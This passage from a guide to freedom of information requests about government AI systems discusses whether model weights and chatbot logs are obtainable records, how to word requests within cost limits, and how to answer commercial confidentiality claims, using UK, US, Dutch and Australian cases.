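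Bloch-Wehba argues that the obstacles to transparency come from privatisation and automation in general, not from how sophisticated the methods are. The law on suppliers' files supports that view. A spreadsheet of 50 rules on a contractor's laptop can be harder to get than a large neural network that an agency trained itself. Access also depends on whose data the supplier used. If the department sent the supplier 10,000 of its own past cases for training, the department probably still has them. Karr, in *Freedom of Information Laws and Access to Government Data*, regards access laws as a flawed but useful way to find out what data governments hold and what they do with it.

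### Querying a database and running a model

Access laws generally do not require a public body to create a record. In *Cleary*, the lawyers also wanted the database behind another study. Researchers had since modified it, and the judge ordered the agency to release the modified version but did not require it to rebuild the original. By the same reasoning, a department that has overwritten the data it used to train a model would not have to reconstruct that data.

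It is less obvious whether searching a database creates a record. The Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. USDOJ* (2021) began with a request for the number of guns traced back to former police ownership each year since 2006. The government had data on individual guns but had not compiled the totals. The trial court decided that a search would create a new record. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called that ruling dangerous because it could have kept requesters from a great deal of digital data. The appeals court reversed it, ruling that a query that extracts data already in a database does not create a new record. It sent the case back to establish whether this database could produce the figures.

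European authorities also distinguish existing records from new ones, but their tests differ. Under the British regulator's guidance, the test is whether the body has the "building blocks" of an answer and can put them together without particular skill or judgement. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Typke v Commission* (2017) that anything staff can extract with a database's existing search tools is an existing document, even if nobody has used the tools that way before. If extraction would take a substantial investment, the result is a new document.

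If the housing department's system stores every score, a request for the number of claims that scored above 60 last year needs only a query, even though the department uses a threshold of 70 and has never counted them. A request for the share of flags in each neighbourhood that were wrong may also need only a query if the scores and the investigators' findings are in one database. If an analyst would have to match two systems by hand, the department has a better argument that it would be creating a new record.

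Suppose a requester invents two claimants who differ only in nationality and asks the department to score them. A court would probably call the scores new records, because they would depend on facts that the requester supplied, whereas the gun totals summarised data the government already had. This is an inference from the database cases, none of which decided the question. The requester could reasonably argue that the department already has the model, that running it takes seconds and no judgement, and that the gun totals did not exist either until someone ran the query. That argument is even weaker for a language model, which can give different replies to the same input, so nobody can say that the reply was already in the files.

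A requester can also seek the same evidence by asking for stored scores and the inputs that produced them, with identifying details removed, or for the results of any tests the department ran on invented claimants. A requester who obtains the weights and code instead might get no help in running them. In *Aguiar v. DEA* (2021), which the Department of Justice guide cites, the appeals court in Washington found no general duty to present information in a form the requester can use.

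### Model weights

None of these cases concerned model weights, so any conclusion about them is an inference, though some inferences are much safer than others.

It is unsettled whether a model's weights are software. Justia's *2003 Florida Code* (2003) contains an older definition of data processing software as "programs and routines". A file of weights is a set of numbers that does nothing until a program reads it, so it looks more like data. The distinction matters little in Florida, because the state's list of public records ends with "other material". It could decide a case in Arkansas, where the definition of public records, in a copy published by the Arkansas Department of Labor (2013), covers "data compilations in any medium" that record the performance of official functions. If weights are data, the exclusion for bought software does not apply to them. The supplier would answer that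 the program is useless without its weights and that it licensed the two as one product.

| Model | US federal act | UK act | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in-house | Probably a record | Held | Inference, with support from *Cleary* |
| Bought and installed | Doubtful if the licence restricts copying | Probably held | Inference; *Gilmore* points against the requester |
| Open-weight model, adapted by the government | Adapted weights probably a record | Held | Inference, with support from *Cleary* |
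| Hosted | Not a record | Not held, unless the supplier keeps the weights for the department | Strong inference from *Forsham* |

**A model built in-house** has weights that the department created from its own cases and relies on every day. Like Philen's programs, the weights are specific to one set of data and preserve what the department learned from it. The exemption used to withhold her programs should be harder to use here, because she was still revising them as she tested her hypotheses, while a model that already scores claims is more like a settled rule. Experimental versions that the department never adopted would be easier to withhold.

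When a federal agency has bought and installed a model, the four control factors under the federal act conflict. The supplier means to keep control, and the licence prevents the agency from disposing of the weights as it likes, but staff rely on the model and the agency has built it into its work. The judge in *Gilmore* gave most weight to the licence. A court that considered all four factors might well decide differently. Under the UK act, a body holds information unless it does so only on someone else's behalf, regardless of who owns the copyright. A department that runs a model for its own purposes therefore holds the weights, and the argument would move on to commercial confidentiality.

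**An adapted open-weight model.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. A department might take one and train it further on its own letters and decisions. One common method leaves the original table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 65,536 numbers. A requester can ask for those 65,536 numbers, which are the department's own work, and for the exact name and version of the original model, then download W and do the addition. If the department saved only the combined table, subtracting W gives the change. Requesting only the change also avoids a dispute about the original weights, which resemble the generic software that the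 judge in *Cleary* contrasted with Philen's programs. If a contractor did the training, the requester first has to find out whether the contract made the department the owner of the numbers or required the contractor to deliver them.

When the supplier hosts the model, the agency has never had the weights, so under *Forsham* they are not agency records. The 2007 amendment is unlikely to change that, because the supplier keeps the weights to serve all its customers, not to manage one agency's records. The UK act leads to the same result for the same practical reason.

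It is less certain that an agency holds a customised hosted model. Some suppliers let a customer train a private version but keep the resulting weights on their own computers. If the contract says that the agency owns that version, a requester can cite the passage in *Gilmore* about government-owned records to argue for access. If the contract gives the agency only a right to send inputs and receive outputs, the requester has little basis for that argument. In both cases the agency chose the training examples and sent them to the supplier, so it should still have a copy to disclose.

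An agency might also argue that it did not create a log of a model's replies. According to a LexBlog post, the court in *Cause of Action Institute* (2021), a case about officials' web browsing histories, doubted whether agencies "created" records that a browser had generated automatically. This argument would be weak if staff had downloaded the log, because the agency would then have obtained it, and weaker still if they had used it to check decisions. A requester can therefore ask for any logs that staff exported or reviewed, as well as the prompts they wrote.

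## Wording the request and keeping within limits of cost and time

The wording of a request for records about an AI system affects how long officials must search, and a long search can lead to a fee or a refusal. A broad request makes sense when nobody outside the public body knows what documents exist. A narrow request is quicker to answer and harder to refuse, but it can miss a document the requester didn't know to name.

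### Forty-two requests about six programs

*Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018) describes 42 broad requests that Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent to public bodies in 23 American states about six prediction programs. The two professors wanted to learn what policy judgments each program contained and to assess how useful and fair it was, and no single document was likely to be enough for that.

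Sixteen of the requests went to courts and concerned a risk score that the Arnold Foundation, a private charity, had developed to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Five courts supplied records, four never replied, one only acknowledged the request and four had nothing to supply. Only two refused outright, even though the foundation's agreements with some courts contained secrecy clauses.

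Oklahoma asked for about $2,500 to process a request. A request for only the contract and the latest test report would probably have cost much less. Only one agency, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied a full algorithm and the history of its development. The county used the algorithm to screen reports of child abuse and neglect.

Brauneis and Goodman name three obstacles: agencies had not created adequate records about their algorithms, they had not made contractors disclose enough, and contractors claimed trade secrecy. They thought contractors claimed secrecy too widely, but did not consider this the biggest obstacle. Better wording does little about the first two, because a request can't produce a test report that nobody wrote. But it can make the gap obvious. If a requester asks for "the test report on which the agency relied when it approved the system" and the agency has none,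 the requester can report its absence as a finding.

Their results do not give a success rate for requests about government algorithms in general. They picked well-known, widely used programs rather than a random sample, and more than a third of their requests went to courts, which many states treat differently from other public bodies. The laws also varied from state to state. They did not send broad and narrow versions of the same request to comparable agencies, so their figures don't show how much the breadth of a request mattered.

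### The technology secretary's ChatGPT history

A British case comes closer to that comparison, because the same department answered a broad request and a narrow one about the same man's records. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT at work. On 14 January 2025, a requester asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for Kyle's full ChatGPT history. In a later letter in *FOI2025-00211* (2025), DSIT attributes the request to Chris Stokel-Walker and mentions that New Scientist reported on it.

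The request covered everything in the account, although it looked precise. It specified the history as OpenAI's export function would produce it, and linked to the instructions. According to DSIT's *Response* (2025), that export consisted of a web page of the chats, a metadata file in JSON format, and any attachments. Kyle had also used the account for personal matters, which the department did not regard as information it held. The department estimated that making the JSON file readable and separating the official material would take more than 24 hours, and refused the request on grounds of cost.

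A requester could have challenged that estimate, because JSON is a plain text format that software can convert easily and the department gave no breakdown of the hours. However, the department also suggested a narrower request, for a plain text copy of the prompts Kyle had written as secretary of state and the responses to them. It could take these from the web page within the limit.

DSIT received a request in those words the same day, 11 February, and released the text on 11 March. It contained seven questions with ChatGPT's answers. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and how to explain antimatter to someone without a scientific background. The department took 20 working days to answer each request, so the first wording delayed the release by four weeks.

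The narrow wording also meant that the released text had no dates, so readers can't tell whether Kyle asked about AI adoption before or after a particular policy announcement. Now that the department has identified the seven exchanges, a request for their dates should take very little work.

Other people then asked for more, with mixed results.

| Date of request, 2025 | What the requester wanted | Reply |
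|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Full export of Kyle's ChatGPT account | Refused on cost |
| 11 February | Plain text of Kyle's official prompts and responses | Released |
| 14 March | Four other named ministers' official use of ChatGPT and other generative AI | Held, but refused as too burdensome |
| 19 March | Official ChatGPT use by all the department's ministers since 5 July 2024, or only Kyle's if that cost too much | Referred to the earlier release; no other minister had used ChatGPT officially |
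| 29 March | Any chatbot records of the department's staff, plus policies, emails and briefings | Refused |
| 1 April | The same for all UK ministers | Refused on cost |

DSIT answered the two requests from mid-March on the same day. It told the first requester that it held information about the four ministers' use of generative AI, and told the second that ministers other than Kyle had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. If both replies are right, the four ministers' records must come from some other product. Someone who read only the second reply might wrongly conclude that these ministers used no chatbots.

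The first reply may be wrong. The department described a large volume of data containing material unrelated to "the issue" of Kyle's ChatGPT history, but the requester had not asked about Kyle. It also suggested narrowing the part of the request about an email with a specific subject line, but the request had no such part. Officials seem to have reused text written for somebody else, so it is doubtful whether they measured the burden of this request. The requester would have had good grounds to ask for a review. A new request for the name of each AI product the four ministers had used officially would also take little work to answer, and would resolve the apparent contradiction.

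The requests of 29 March (published as DSIT's *FOI2025-00257*, 2025) and 1 April had other problems. Both asked for records "including but not limited to" a list of items, which gives officials no clear point to stop searching. Both also combined chat logs with emails and briefings about chatbots, although the logs are kept in a different place from the rest. In reply to the April request, DSIT advised naming the chatbot, the minister and a date range, but warned that even a narrower request might cost too much.

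The requester of 19 March told the department what to provide if answering the whole request would cost too much. Others could do the same, so that a refusal on cost would not force them to start again.

### Officials' chatbot records elsewhere

Officials' conversations with chatbots are useful evidence of how a government uses hosted models, because they contain the input and the output. The UK regulator's guidance, ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, confirms that the Freedom of Information Act covers prompts staff write for work and the replies they receive, if the public body holds a record of them. If the AI tool keeps past conversations, the body must search it for any that a request covers. The body cannot withhold a chatbot's reply on the grounds that it is inaccurate.

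The agency may not have kept the records a requester wants. In April 2025, government departments told New Scientist that they did not retain the prompts that civil servants typed into Redbox, an internal government chatbot. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) quotes the law firm's data protection specialist Jon Baines, who found it surprising that the government couldn't retrieve them. A requester who gets this answer can still ask for the tool's retention settings, any decision to adopt those settings, and documents into which staff pasted the tool's output.

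In Scotland, a requester asked for everything ministers had typed into ChatGPT since the start of 2024. After a review, the government replied that ministers had made no logged visits to ChatGPT from government devices (Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* (2025)). But it kept access logs for only six months and answered in April 2025, so the logs could not have covered most of 2024. They also would not show a minister using ChatGPT on a personal phone. The reply is therefore fairly good evidence about the previous winter but almost none about the spring of 2024.

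Broad requests have worked much better in Washington state. The broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). Bellingham and Everett replied fastest and most fully, while Seattle sent its records in instalments. The cities redacted some chats, including computer code for tracking homeless encampments and details of a police investigation.

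The logs showed that Everett's mayor had sent a member of Congress a letter written entirely by ChatGPT from a three-sentence prompt, without disclosing this. They also showed an Everett employee correcting ChatGPT for saying that 29 public comments expressed concern about rapid development, when most seemed to support more housing. A Bellingham employee had asked ChatGPT to help make sure that a preferred supplier won a large contract. The city opened an independent investigation after the broadcasters found the messages, according to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026). The best argument for a broad request is that a requester would have had trouble asking for that conversation specifically without already knowing about it.

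These requests probably succeeded where the British ones failed for several reasons. Washington's law does not let an agency refuse a request for identifiable records just because it is overbroad. Staff also apparently retrieved their own logs, which spread the work across many people; some logs end with an employee asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history. And the broadcasters asked for one product's logs over a fixed period, which is much clearer than asking for any record relating to AI.

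The releases were still incomplete. They contained no chats by elected officials, although Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told Sanford that she used both ChatGPT and Claude. She called the chats "transitory" and said they weren't saved because she had not been logged in. Requesters can address this gap by asking for the policy on staff accounts as well as the logs. Terse, in *ChatGPT chat history (Kent Police Department)*, asked a police department in the same state for both, specifying sessions since 1 March 2023 on city-owned devices or for work.

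A similar request about senior US defence officials has reached court. On 31 July 2026, The War Horse, a non-profit news organisation, asked the Department of Defense for records of the officials' use of generative AI. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) announced a lawsuit on The War Horse's behalf on 15 September, after the department missed the legal deadline. The suit seeks records created by the defence secretary, the deputy, under and assistant secretaries, the head of the department's AI office and key advisers. The department will probably argue that some of the prompts are classified. That argument will be harder to apply to a list of the products each official used.

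### The British limits on cost and burden

The UK act lets a body refuse a request if answering it would cost more than a fixed limit. Regulations from 2004 set the limit at £600 for central government and £450 for most other bodies, and value staff time at £25 an hour:

£600 / £25 = 24 hours

£450 / £25 = 18 hours

The limit does not rise for important systems, and the body does not have to weigh the public interest. The regulator's October 2026 guidance still refers to the cost limit and announces no new figures, but ministers can change the figures by regulation, so a requester should check the current ones.

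Officials may count toward the cost limit the time it takes to establish whether they hold the information, and to locate, retrieve and extract it, but not the time they spend considering exemptions or blacking out exempt passages. In Kyle's case, the department regarded his personal chats as information it did not hold, so it could count the work of separating them as extraction. If it had treated them as held but exempt, it could not have counted the work of removing them.

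Suppose someone asks the housing department for all emails about its fraud score, and a search finds 6,000. If an official needs 30 seconds to decide whether each one is relevant, the work takes 50 hours and costs £1,250, about twice the central government limit. The official might find the contract, the current list of inputs and the latest accuracy report in three hours. The requester would probably learn more from those documents than from the emails, unless they wanted to know who had ignored a warning.

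Splitting a large request into several small ones does not usually avoid the limit, because a body may add together the costs of similar requests it receives within 60 working days from one person or from people acting together. The body doesn't have to search up to the limit and send what it finds, but it must offer reasonable advice on how to narrow the request. The Kyle case shows that it can be worth following this advice exactly.

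Section 14 of the act also allows a body to refuse a vexatious request, and a request can be vexatious solely because of the work involved. Bodies tend to rely on this when most of the work would be redaction, which doesn't count towards the cost limit. In refusing the request about the four ministers, DSIT cited the regulator's three conditions for such a refusal: the request covers a substantial volume of information, the body can substantiate real concerns about exempt material, and it can't easily isolate that material because it is scattered throughout.

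The purpose of the request does matter here. The department quoted a 2018 Upper Tribunal ruling that a clear public interest does not prevent a refusal, but that bodies must weigh it against the burden. British requesters don't have to explain why they want information, but with a large request it may help to give a reason, such as that the score affects 100,000 claimants and the department has published no error rates. It also helps to exclude material that would need redaction. For example, a requester who wants error rates can tell the department to leave out claimants' details and junior officials' names.

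### American fees and faster processing

US federal agencies can't refuse a request simply because it would take more than 24 hours, but they may charge for the work. Commercial requesters pay for searching, copying and the time officials spend reviewing documents. News organisations, and educational or scientific institutions with no commercial purpose, pay only for copying beyond the first 100 pages. Everyone else gets two hours of searching and 100 pages free. An agency that misses its deadline generally can't charge search fees, except in unusual circumstances or for very large requests.

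A requester can also ask for a fee waiver. The agency must grant it if disclosure is likely to contribute significantly to public understanding of what the government does and is not primarily in the requester's commercial interest. An application is stronger if it explains, for example, that the agency scores 100,000 claims a year, that the requested report contains unpublished error rates, and that the requester will publish an analysis of them. Saying only that the subject is important is rarely enough. Terse stated that the police records would be made public and that the request was not commercial, and asked to know the total charges in advance. Requesters can also set a maximum they will pay, to avoid an unexpected bill like the one from Oklahoma.

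Expedited processing moves a request ahead of others. The requester has to show a compelling need, which usually means either an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or an urgent need to inform the public about government activity. Only people primarily engaged in spreading information can rely on the second ground. In a complaint against the Department of Justice, the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, said that it regularly writes and publishes information, and a campaign group would need to present similar facts. The agency has 10 days to decide whether to expedite. If it agrees, it must process the request as soon as practicable, but there is no fixed deadline.

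Urgency is hard to show for a system that has been running for years, unless something is about to happen. A vote next month on renewing the supplier's contract would be a much better reason than general public interest in AI.

Names and dates narrow a federal request without making it useless. Democracy Forward (2026), a legal advocacy group, asked the Department of Defense for ethics guidance from one office to one official, from 25 January 2025 until the date of the search. That closing date is worth copying in the United States because it includes documents the agency creates while the request waits in a queue. It would not work under the UK act, which covers what the body holds when the request arrives.

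### How long a refusal takes to overturn

A request can take much longer than the statutory deadline if the body refuses it. In Britain, a body usually has 20 working days to respond, and a requester who is refused normally has 40 working days to ask for an internal review. The review should take another 20 working days, or up to 40 in a complicated case. Even a requester who asks for a review immediately will therefore usually wait at least eight weeks before going to the regulator, which has no statutory deadline for its decision. Either side then has 28 days to appeal to the tribunal, which can easily add months.

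In the US federal system, requesters have at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who has 20 working days to decide. They can skip the appeal and sue if the agency misses its first deadline. The War Horse sued about two and a half weeks after the agency's initial 20 working days ran out. On 1 October 2025, Democracy Forward sued four agencies for not answering requests from June and July about the use of AI in writing federal regulations (Mintz, 2025). Suing puts the dispute before a judge, but the records may still arrive slowly, and few individual requesters can afford it.

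Once the period for objecting to a Dutch refusal ends, the authority has six weeks to decide on the objection, or twelve if it uses an advisory committee. It can extend either deadline by six weeks.

Backlogs slow requests down. According to an article recommended by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American press freedom group, "significant" staff cuts are causing backlogs to rise at federal agencies. Markson (2026), in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*, reports that monitored British government bodies received 94,526 requests in 2025, about 14 per cent more than the 83,041 received in 2024 and the most since monitoring began in 2005.

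If a department replaces its model every six months, a year-long dispute may end with the release of test results for a model two versions old. When a system changes this quickly, it is better to ask early for the documents that change least, such as the contract and the list of inputs, and to send a separate request for new test results while an appeal over the old ones continues.

### Requests written with AI

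AI may be one cause of the increase. Officials have told the British regulator that people now use AI to write requests, and that these requests can be long, repetitive and wider in scope. David Hamilton, Scotland's information commissioner, has also partly attributed unprecedented numbers of requests to AI. But mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) cautions that it is not yet clear whether AI is the direct cause, and the regulator says only that it "may explain" the rise. The annual totals can't show whether AI is the cause, because they don't record how people wrote their requests.

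The regulator, the ICO, issued guidance for public bodies in May 2026, and the current version is dated 22 October. According to that guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a request written with AI is valid if it meets the act's ordinary requirements, even if it misstates the law or cites a ruling that does not exist. Public bodies must still answer it and should politely correct the mistake. They can refuse it on the usual grounds of cost or burden, or if the requester is using AI to send repeated requests for much the same information.

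The regulator also says that bodies may consider refusal when a group uses AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign. A researcher surveying 300 councils can explain that one short request to each places little burden on any of them. Asking 50 supporters to send AI-written variations of a request to one department would be much riskier, and would produce little that a single request could not.

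Delay is the greater danger for most requesters. When a body asks for clarification, the 20 working days start again once the requester replies. If it asks on day 15 and the requester takes three working days to reply, the answer may not be due until day 38. The regulator advises requesters who use AI to check that it has not widened the request, misstated the law or introduced an unsuitable tone. A language model can still help by suggesting documents a department might have, but the requester should then delete any they would not read.

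### A model request

The request below is addressed to the British housing department with the fraud score and covers the six things to find out about a system. It asks mostly for single documents, because officials can find those quickly. Item 4 is the most likely to cause a dispute over commercial confidentiality or security, so someone who needs the rest soon could request it later.

An American requester would change the name of the law, state the most they will pay and ask for a fee waiver. Federal agencies must supply records but don't have to answer questions, so items 1 and 6 should begin "records sufficient to show". That wording also lets officials stop searching once they find one document with the answer.

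> Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, please send me the following information about any software that scores or ranks housing benefit claims for risk of fraud, whether or not the department calls it AI: (1) the product's name, its supplier and the date the department began using it; (2) the business case and the current contract, including schedules and amendments; (3) the current list of inputs, the score at which a claim goes to an investigator, and the instructions to investigators; (4) the current source code and model weights or, if the supplier hosts the model, the prompt, settings and model version; (5) the most recent report on the software's accuracy, and the most recent report comparing its results for different groups of claimants; and (6) for each month from June to November 2026, the number of claims scored, claims flagged, flags that investigators confirmed as fraud,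 and complaints. Please include anything a supplier holds on the department's behalf. I do not need emails, claimants' personal details or the names of junior staff. If the whole request would exceed the cost limit, please treat it as a request for items 1, 3 and 5 only, and tell me roughly how many hours each of the other items would take. If an exemption applies to part of a document, please send the rest and tell me which exemption you have used.

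## Answering a claim of commercial confidentiality

The housing department might reply to the model request that the contract, the list of inputs and the accuracy report are all "commercially sensitive". This could mean that a document contains a trade secret, that releasing it would harm someone's business, or that releasing it would break a promise to the department's supplier. Each claim has its own legal test, so evidence for one may be useless for another. According to Online Journalism Blog's *What to do if your FOI is refused under ‘commercial sensitivity’*, British authorities often misuse these exemptions as a catch-all. A requester should therefore start by asking which claim the authority is making about each document.

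| Claim | UK act | US federal act | Dutch Woo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Section 43(1): secret, valuable because it is secret, and protected by reasonable steps. Public interest test applies | Exemption 4: a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used in making a product | No separate ground |
| Harm to commercial interests | Section 43(2): disclosure would cause harm, or would be likely to. Public interest test applies | Not a separate ground, but the agency must foresee harm before it withholds | Competitively sensitive business data, if the harm outweighs the interest in disclosure |
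| Breach of confidence | Section 41: someone else supplied the information and would probably win a lawsuit over its release. Absolute | Exemption 4: commercial information from outside the federal government that its owner keeps private | Business and manufacturing data that a company supplied in confidence. Absolute |

Suppliers sometimes also object on grounds of copyright, which is a separate argument. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025 in a case about BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills.

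### The British tests

Few documents about a government AI system are likely to be trade secrets. ICO guidance on section 43 cites a 2010 tribunal decision that the term suggests something technical and unique, achieved with difficulty and investment. A new way of matching claimants' names across databases might qualify, but a list of inputs probably wouldn't if they all come from questions on the public claim form. A body that establishes something is a trade secret doesn't have to prove harm separately, but it still has to apply the public interest test.

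A body that relies on harm to commercial interests must explain how this particular information would cause the harm. In a 2018 case about the sale of an airport, a tribunal gave the example of a widget manufacturer, which could not simply rely on widgets being a competitive business. By that standard, a supplier can't just say that many companies sell fraud-detection software. It might succeed if the contract would reveal that it charges unusually little for the software and makes its money on training.

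A body can argue that harm is more likely than not, or that it is less likely but still a real and significant risk. The weaker claim is easier to establish but counts for less in the public interest test.

The body also needs evidence of what the supplier thinks. Derry City Council withheld details of its agreement with Ryanair, arguing that disclosure would hurt the airline, but it had never asked Ryanair. The tribunal refused to speculate about the airline's concerns and disregarded the argument.

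Breach of confidence is harder to establish, but the exemption is absolute. The first step in the ICO's *How do you apply section 41?* is to check that the body obtained the information from someone else. The information must be more than trivial and not already public, and the supplier must have provided it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence. If the information is commercial, disclosure must also cause the supplier some detriment. Finally, the supplier must be more likely than not to win if it sued, so an arguable case is not enough.

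The public interest also matters under section 41, because the supplier would lose a lawsuit for breach of confidence if disclosure was in the public interest. But the starting point is less favourable to the requester. The body has to justify secrecy under section 43, whereas under section 41 the public interest in disclosure must be strong enough to override an existing duty of confidence.

Section 41 doesn't normally cover information the body produced itself, such as the housing department's own accuracy test, unless releasing it would reveal something the supplier had said in confidence. It doesn't normally cover the agreed terms of a contract either. In 2008 the Department of Health tried to use it to withhold a contract for an electronic recruitment service for the NHS, arguing that it had obtained all the information in the contract from the supplier, Methods Consulting. The tribunal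 found that the two sides had agreed the terms, so neither had obtained them from the other. Section 41 may still cover a technical schedule that describes how a supplier's product works.

### Exemption 4 and the Woo

American federal law became less favourable to requesters in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. Under a 1974 test, an agency that wanted to withhold commercial information usually had to show that disclosure would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm, or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm requirement because it found no basis for it in the statute's wording.

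Bloch-Wehba describes the new two-part test: the owner customarily and actually keeps the information secret, and the government has promised to do the same. The Court ruled that information meeting both conditions is confidential, but left open whether the promise is necessary. A requester can still point out that an agency made no promise, but can't count on winning on that point.

The requirement to show harm has partly returned through the 2016 amendment, under which an agency must reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. The Court did not apply this rule in 2019 because the newspaper's request was older than the amendment. Lower courts then disagreed about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. A California trial judge ruled in 2019 that the loss of secrecy is itself the harm, which leaves the amendment with almost no effect on this exemption.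 In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York required harm to the supplier's commercial or financial interests. The agency still won because it showed how competitors could use a drug company's unpublished information.

Exemption 4 covers commercial information only if the agency obtained it "from a person", which includes companies but not other federal agencies. Error rates that an agency's own staff measured should therefore fall outside the exemption, unless they reveal something the supplier provided, so it helps to ask who carried out a test.

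When someone requests information that may be confidential, the agency normally notifies the supplier, who can sue to stop the release in what Americans call a "reverse FOIA" suit. Bloch-Wehba cites a commentator who thinks the mere threat of such a suit makes agencies more likely to work with contractors to prevent disclosure.

Dutch courts have interpreted the absolute ground narrowly, so that it protects data only if they reveal something about a company's technical operations, production process, sales, customers or suppliers. If other competitively sensitive data are more than five years old, the authority must explain why the harm still outweighs the interest in disclosure. The absolute ground would not normally cover an accuracy test by a ministry's own staff, because no company supplied it.

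### How contracts create secrecy

The Arnold Foundation, a charity, offered courts its risk score for people awaiting trial, the Public Safety Assessment, free of charge and published its nine factors and the points for each. Even so, some of the foundation's agreements barred courts from disclosing information about the tool, and several public bodies told Brauneis and Goodman that contracts prevented them from releasing some or all of what the two had requested. Goodman said you could see which side had written the contracts.

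The foundation then said that it no longer required confidentiality and would amend existing agreements. But San Francisco Superior Court had not removed the clause from its contract, according to the Benton Institute's *When the Government Rules by Software, Citizens are Left in the Dark*. A requester who encounters such a clause can ask the supplier in writing to consent to disclosure. If the supplier agrees, the public body loses its best reason for refusing.

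An agency's promise to keep a supplier's information secret doesn't necessarily defeat a request for it. British public bodies can't contract out of the Freedom of Information Act, and the regulator advises them to be wary of clauses that make a whole contract confidential. Connecticut prohibits public contracts that impair the right to see public records. In 2005 a court there upheld a finding that an agency had broken the state's access law by acquiring a computer system that made it harder to answer requests. In a 1978 case about drug prices, a New York court ruled that the state could not evade its access law by agreeing not to disclose the data. Under the US federal act, however, a promise of secrecy can help to make commercial information exempt.

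Florida puts more responsibility on suppliers. In 2003 a Florida appeals court ruled, in *SePRO v. Department of Environmental Protection*, that a company loses trade secret protection if it gives documents to an agency without identifying them as secret. The supplier therefore has to decide what is secret before it knows who will ask for it. Under the British approach, the public body consults the supplier after a request arrives, when the supplier may want to hide an embarrassing report.

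A cautious supplier can stamp every page "confidential", so a stamp should count only as a claim that someone still has to justify. In 2023, a British tribunal considered a report on drug misuse that a government advisory council had marked "confidential". Nobody could explain why the council had done so, and the tribunal ruled that the word alone did not create a duty of confidence.

### A contract with most of its pages blacked out

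In November 2023, NHS England awarded a group led by the American company Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. The contract covered the Federated Data Platform, software that brings together information such as waiting lists and operating theatre schedules. NHS England published the contract the next month, but redacted much of the section on protecting personal data. The campaign group Good Law Project counted 417 completely blacked-out pages out of 586, or 71 per cent, and threatened legal action.

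Redaction on this scale is hard to reconcile with a 2011 tribunal ruling about Channel 4, a publicly owned broadcaster. Channel 4 argued that its entire agreement with Sky to distribute a television channel was exempt, and that examining each clause would be disproportionate. The tribunal disagreed, because a document can contain both information that a public body must release and information that it may withhold. Parts of the NHS contract, such as the detailed prices and the description of Palantir's software, may well qualify for an exemption. It is much less clear how a rival could profit from knowing the rules for handling patients' data, since the NHS would presumably want any supplier to accept them.

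Sanders and colleagues report that American cities also often withhold their contracts for surveillance technology. Journalists investigating a $40 million public safety plan in New Orleans, which included cameras and number plate readers, found that some of the records the city released were incomplete or inaccurate.

### The code that counted Australia's Senate votes

A public body can also have its own trade secrets. In 2013 Michael Cordover asked the Australian Electoral Commission for the source code of EasyCount, the program it used to count Senate votes. Australians rank Senate candidates, and the count transfers votes between candidates in many rounds, so officials can't realistically do it by hand. The commission refused. It also used EasyCount to run elections for unions and other organisations for a fee, and it argued that publishing the code would help its competitors.

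In *Cordover v. Australian Electoral Commission* (2015), the Administrative Appeals Tribunal agreed that the commission's Senate vote-counting code was a trade secret. The Australian exemption has no public interest test, so the tribunal could not weigh the commission's fees against voters' interest in checking how their senators were elected. A British tribunal would have had to weigh them, but it might have reached the same result, since British tribunals have also protected public bodies that compete for business. In 2016, one allowed Poole council to withhold the prices it charged schools for payroll services. But the accuracy of a national election is a much stronger reason for disclosure than the price of payroll services.

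Australian electoral law sets out the method of counting, so the method was never secret. Cordover needed the code to find out whether the program followed the law. If the authorities publish the ballots, outsiders can also check this by writing their own program and comparing the results. Andrew Conway, Michelle Blom, Lee Naish and Vanessa Teague did this for council elections in New South Wales and found an error in the official software that probably kept a candidate in Griffith from winning a seat in 2012. The Australian Electoral Commission has published the preferences on Senate ballots in full since 2016, which makes the lack of access to the code less serious.

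### Whether openness would drive suppliers away

The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure can discourage investment. Suppose a small company spends £2 million developing a fraud model, and a rival obtains the code and weights through a public records request. The rival can sell the same product without paying to develop it, and the next company may decide not to invest. In a 2012 case about a London council's leisure services, a tribunal accepted that revealing one company's commercial secrets would make the whole market less competitive, at the public's expense.

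A claim of commercial confidentiality is strong for code and weights but weak for most other documents a requester might want. A rival can't rebuild a model from knowing that four out of five of its flags were wrong. The supplier might still lose customers over that figure, but only because they would learn how well the product works. The British regulator recognises *unwarranted* damage to reputation as a reason for secrecy, and it is difficult to see how damage from accurate test results would be unwarranted. American requesters are in a weaker position if the supplier did the testing and kept the results private, because lost sales are a commercial harm.

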